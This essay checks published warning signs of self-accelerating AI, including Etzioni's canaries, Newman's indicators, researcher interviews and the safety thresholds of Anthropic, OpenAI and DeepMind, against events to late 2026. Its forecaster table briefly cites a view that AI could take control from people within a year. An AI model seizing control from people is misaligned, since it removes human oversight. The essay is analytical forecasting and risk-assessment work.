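Several people published lists of signs early enough for us to check them now. None has both deadlines and probabilities, so some of the verdicts below are matters of opinion.

### Etzioni's canaries

In February 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed four "canaries" in MIT Technology Review, signs that would warn us superintelligence was close: AI that formulates its own learning problems, cars that drive as well as people do, AI doctors that can handle the whole job, and AI that passes a limited Turing test, such as a few minutes of conversation that takes common sense. He rejected victories at games such as Go as a sign, because people had done most of the work of setting up the problem.

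Chatbots passed the conversation test years ago. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but Etzioni had said that limited services that merely have fewer accidents would not count as a sign. AI answers medical questions well but does not do everything a doctor does. MetaRSI changes its own training data, but people still decide what counts as success, so it formulates only part of the problem.

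Etzioni gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can work out how far he should have changed his mind. Two of his canaries, driving and examining patients, also have little to do with self-optimising AI. AI could take over AI research without learning to do either, so slow progress on them is very weak evidence against acceleration.

### Newman's fast and slow scenarios

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest futures he could argue for and looked for signs that would distinguish them. In the slow one, AI by 2035 has changed the economy about as much as the smartphone changed daily life. In the fast one, AI can cheaply replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, though probably not before the end of 2028. If the fast scenario was right, he expected major progress on many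 of his signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

| Newman's sign | By December 2026 | Does the wording allow a verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models take at least one more major step in 2025 | Yes. An OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer | Mostly |
| The same training works on tasks without clear right answers | Partly. METR found none of the evaluations that AI designed useful | No, because he set no standard |
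| AI can do work that needs context from across an organisation | Partly. Six models fell short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's own tasks | No |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and becomes harder to trick | Unclear. Developers are still looking for ways to stop jailbreaks | No |
| Agents do long, open-ended tasks, and spread beyond early adopters | Yes in programming, less clearly elsewhere | Mostly |
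| A larger model brings a broad leap, preferably by the end of 2025 | Probably, but in April 2026 | Only if companies publish model sizes |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Yes. Anthropic's spending on computing grows about fourfold a year | Yes |
| At least one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models | None that people agree on | No |

The larger model in the table is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the model's capability scores, estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

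Three of the eight signs have clearly occurred, which is well short of "more or less all". Counting partial and probable successes could bring the total to six. Newman did not say how many would be enough or give either scenario a probability, so we cannot work out from his list how much anyone should have changed their estimates.

Some signs also separate the two scenarios better than others. In Newman's slow scenario, reasoning models still produce ever more impressive benchmark results, so the Olympiad medal should have done little to change estimates. The scenarios differ sharply on agents. In the slow one, pundits are still announcing "the Year of the Agent" well after 2030, while in the fast one that year is 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion by early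 2026.

Even so, useful agents are much weaker evidence for acceleration than the contrast suggests, because Newman chose the slowest future he could defend. Suppose useful coding agents by 2026 were 90% likely if acceleration is coming and 10% likely in the slow scenario. If that scenario were the only alternative, seeing the agents would raise a 20% estimate of acceleration to 69%. But most people who doubt acceleration expect something in between. If the alternative is split evenly between the slow scenario and a middling future in which such agents were 70% likely, the estimate rises only to 36%.

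Newman thought the most important question was probably how much AI speeds up AI research, but he left it off his list of signs because he doubted that outsiders could find out. In his slow scenario, AI only doubles the speed of researchers looking for breakthroughs. Estimates of the speedup at Anthropic range from a factor of 2.4 on Tadepalli's assumptions to about 10 on Cotra's. This sign has departed further from the slow scenario than most of those he listed, although outsiders can estimate it only roughly.

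### What 25 researchers said would change their minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. They asked the researchers what milestones they expected and what evidence would considerably change their views, and 22 of the interviews produced an answer. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews, followed by demonstrations of AI doing research on its own, in five.

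| Milestone | Who named it | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a 40-hour time horizon | Researcher at a leading company | Reached in November |
| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor | Very probably, though "all correct" is hard to prove |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided | Researcher at a non-profit | Depends on whether fine-tuning an existing model counts |
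| AI proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and shows that it works at scale | PhD student | Not at Anthropic, judging by METR's interviews |
| AI gives researchers a tenfold uplift | Researcher at a non-profit | Disputed |
| Models get better at judging research ideas in fields they were not trained on | Researcher at a large technology company | Some improvement, but Anthropic tested it only on AI research |
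| AI becomes less uneven, with fewer weak areas | Start-up founder | Little sign of it |
| Companies keep many of their most advanced systems for internal use | Forecaster | Partly |
| Nobody can understand how a model works | Researcher at a leading company | Arguably already true in 2025 |

The 40-hour milestone was the best worded. In August 2025, GPT-5's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a person, was 2 hours 17 minutes, so reaching 40 hours would take 4.1 doublings. The researcher who named the milestone assumed one doubling every four months, which put it at the end of 2026. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on 20 November, and the best model could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the match may be a little lucky, but the forecast was still very good. The researcher already expected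 this result and should barely change their estimates because of it, while someone who had expected the trend to break should update much more.

The internal-use milestone has also been partly reached. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an internal model it had no plans to release. But of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, and only a fifth expected public releases. Those who expected this shouldn't become much more worried when a company does it. A company may also hold back a model because it is too expensive to serve, which has little to do with acceleration.

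Whether the tenfold uplift has been reached is still unsettled. The threshold looks precise, but nobody agreed beforehand how to measure it, and the estimates for Anthropic fall on both sides of ten.

Field and colleagues spoke to each person once and kept them anonymous, so the study doesn't record whether they later changed their estimates. Several saw the problem with their own suggestions. Discussing red lines, or limits that should trigger a strong response, the forecaster among them warned, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The table mostly supports this. A 40-hour horizon is easy to check but is weak evidence about whether progress will sustain itself, while an AI devising major new training methods would be strong evidence, if people could agree that it had happened.

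### Anthropic's threshold

A company's safety policy might seem a better place for a sign, since the company has the data and has promised to act. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research, which the company would meet if it had a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if it were to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline pace, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains. The baseline takes into account the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has achieved without such help.

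A doubling of the pace counts only if automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and if the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. The last condition is the closest to self-sustaining acceleration and the hardest for outsiders to check.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR replied in May that it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone, but accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a large speed-up that might come before full automation, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

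Anthropic revised its threshold before publishing its next assessment, the *Risk Report* (2026), in August. This time it put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its best task-based tests had saturated. The company was also fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

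In November METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, though, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed by then. Cotra, reading METR's wider assessment of progress up to October, thought it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed it.

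Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its share offering. In its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

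These statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. Counting expectations also makes sense for a warning, because benchmark trends show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished. Waiting for them could mean making a safety decision too late. But outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

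The declaration should therefore add only a little to METR's findings, since it rests on much of the same evidence. After METR's verdict, the forecaster who had moved from 20% to 34% might have put the chance of such a declaration at 80% if self-sustaining acceleration is coming and 70% if it is not. The declaration would then raise their estimate to 37%. A company selling shares also has legal reasons to mention anything that might go wrong, which makes a warning in that document more likely either way.

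### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading companies set different thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or AI that cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. A lower threshold was AI that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would.

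As of September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one threshold for AI that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost. It had another for AI that has sped up progress to substantially above its historical rate, but the company did not give a figure for "substantially".

METR's results at Anthropic show why the choice of threshold matters. Its benchmark estimates put progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on its assumptions. People could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had reached a twofold threshold, but everyone could agree that it had not reached a fivefold one. However, a company that waited for fivefold progress would already be getting through five years' worth of development in one year by the time it reached the threshold. Three times the old pace would have been a fair compromise, since it was just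 above METR's range in 2026 and one more large speed-up would probably cross it.

DeepMind's wording allows a clear verdict only if the speed-up is very large. When the company reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, any speed-up was presumably below its own threshold, but someone who considered 1.3 times the old pace substantial could have disagreed.

### Signs that gave an answer and signs that mattered

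Signs based on published numbers were easy to check but often changed estimates little, because people had already extrapolated the trend. Spending on data centres and the 40-hour horizon are the best examples. Signs that depended on a breakthrough, good judgement or an understanding of the model could have changed many people's minds, but nobody had written down what would count as meeting them.

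The most useful signs were measurable, and people with rival views expected different results. One was the eight-hour horizon that Greenblatt watched for in 2025. He lowered his expectations when it did not appear. Newman's agents were another, although he could have made the sign much more useful by naming a figure for revenue or task length.

The choice of index also matters. Todd had recommended watching Anthropic's capability index more closely than Epoch AI's public one, because he thought it contained more coding and agent tasks and that these mattered more for starting a feedback loop. METR later found the speed-up on Anthropic's index, while the public one rose steadily until November. That supports his choice, though an index weighted towards tasks that companies train for would also rise faster if the gains were limited to those tasks.

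Almost nobody said what it would mean if a sign failed to appear. Newman came closest by saying that slow and unreliable progress on several signs would be strong evidence against AI with such broad abilities arriving soon. But without a date for each sign, someone who expects such AI soon can always wait another year. Self-driving cars, one of Etzioni's signs, could still arrive in 2040 and seem to confirm a warning from 2020.

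### How forecasters moved

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly publishes revisions, so its forecasts are easier to check than most. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that his median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time of METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four. He had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6.

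*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's dates had become only slightly earlier by August. METR's assessment then had a much larger effect. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. This was five months ahead of their scenario. All of the group's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at 50%.

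Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central figures are well above that. But METR's team would not have been surprised by an overall factor of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be 1.23, which is inside Greenblatt's range. His forecast therefore looks too low, but it is not clearly refuted.

Mowshowitz was more surprised by other people's surprise than by the estimate itself. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz had already brought his dates forward and made only minor changes in November. He argues that anyone who made a large change had missed earlier evidence. This is partly fair, but people had good reason to give an outside evaluator's estimate more weight than the company's own.

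The forecasts from November are hard to compare because they concern different events. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median wait by changing the definition. In her example of full automation, firing a company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. A much earlier milestone would be AI that could make any progress at all without those staff. The table draws mainly on Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*.

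| Forecaster | Event | Estimate in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | A company would rather have AI alone than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; surprising if nothing close arrives by the end of 2028 |
| Benjamin Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 if its internal trend continues |
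| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Paul Christiano | AI takes control from people | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

Most of these people were reacting to the same assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be. Earlier dates also do not necessarily mean a much higher chance of self-sustaining acceleration by 2046. Someone who already put that chance at 85% could raise it by at most 15 percentage points, however many years they brought the date forward.

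In October 2026, just before METR's findings came out, Benjamin Todd scored a wider set of AI forecasts covering 18 months in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Forecasts by superforecasters and the public fell furthest below the actual results, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most and still badly underestimated progress in mathematics. He had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

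These errors are a good reason to distrust very confident predictions that progress is about to slow, but they are weaker evidence that it is accelerating. Forecasters can underestimate a steady trend as easily as an accelerating one, and revenue and test scores don't show whether the returns to AI research are high enough to sustain acceleration. The forecasts also covered a single boom, so most of the misses could be due to AI improving faster than expected in that one period.
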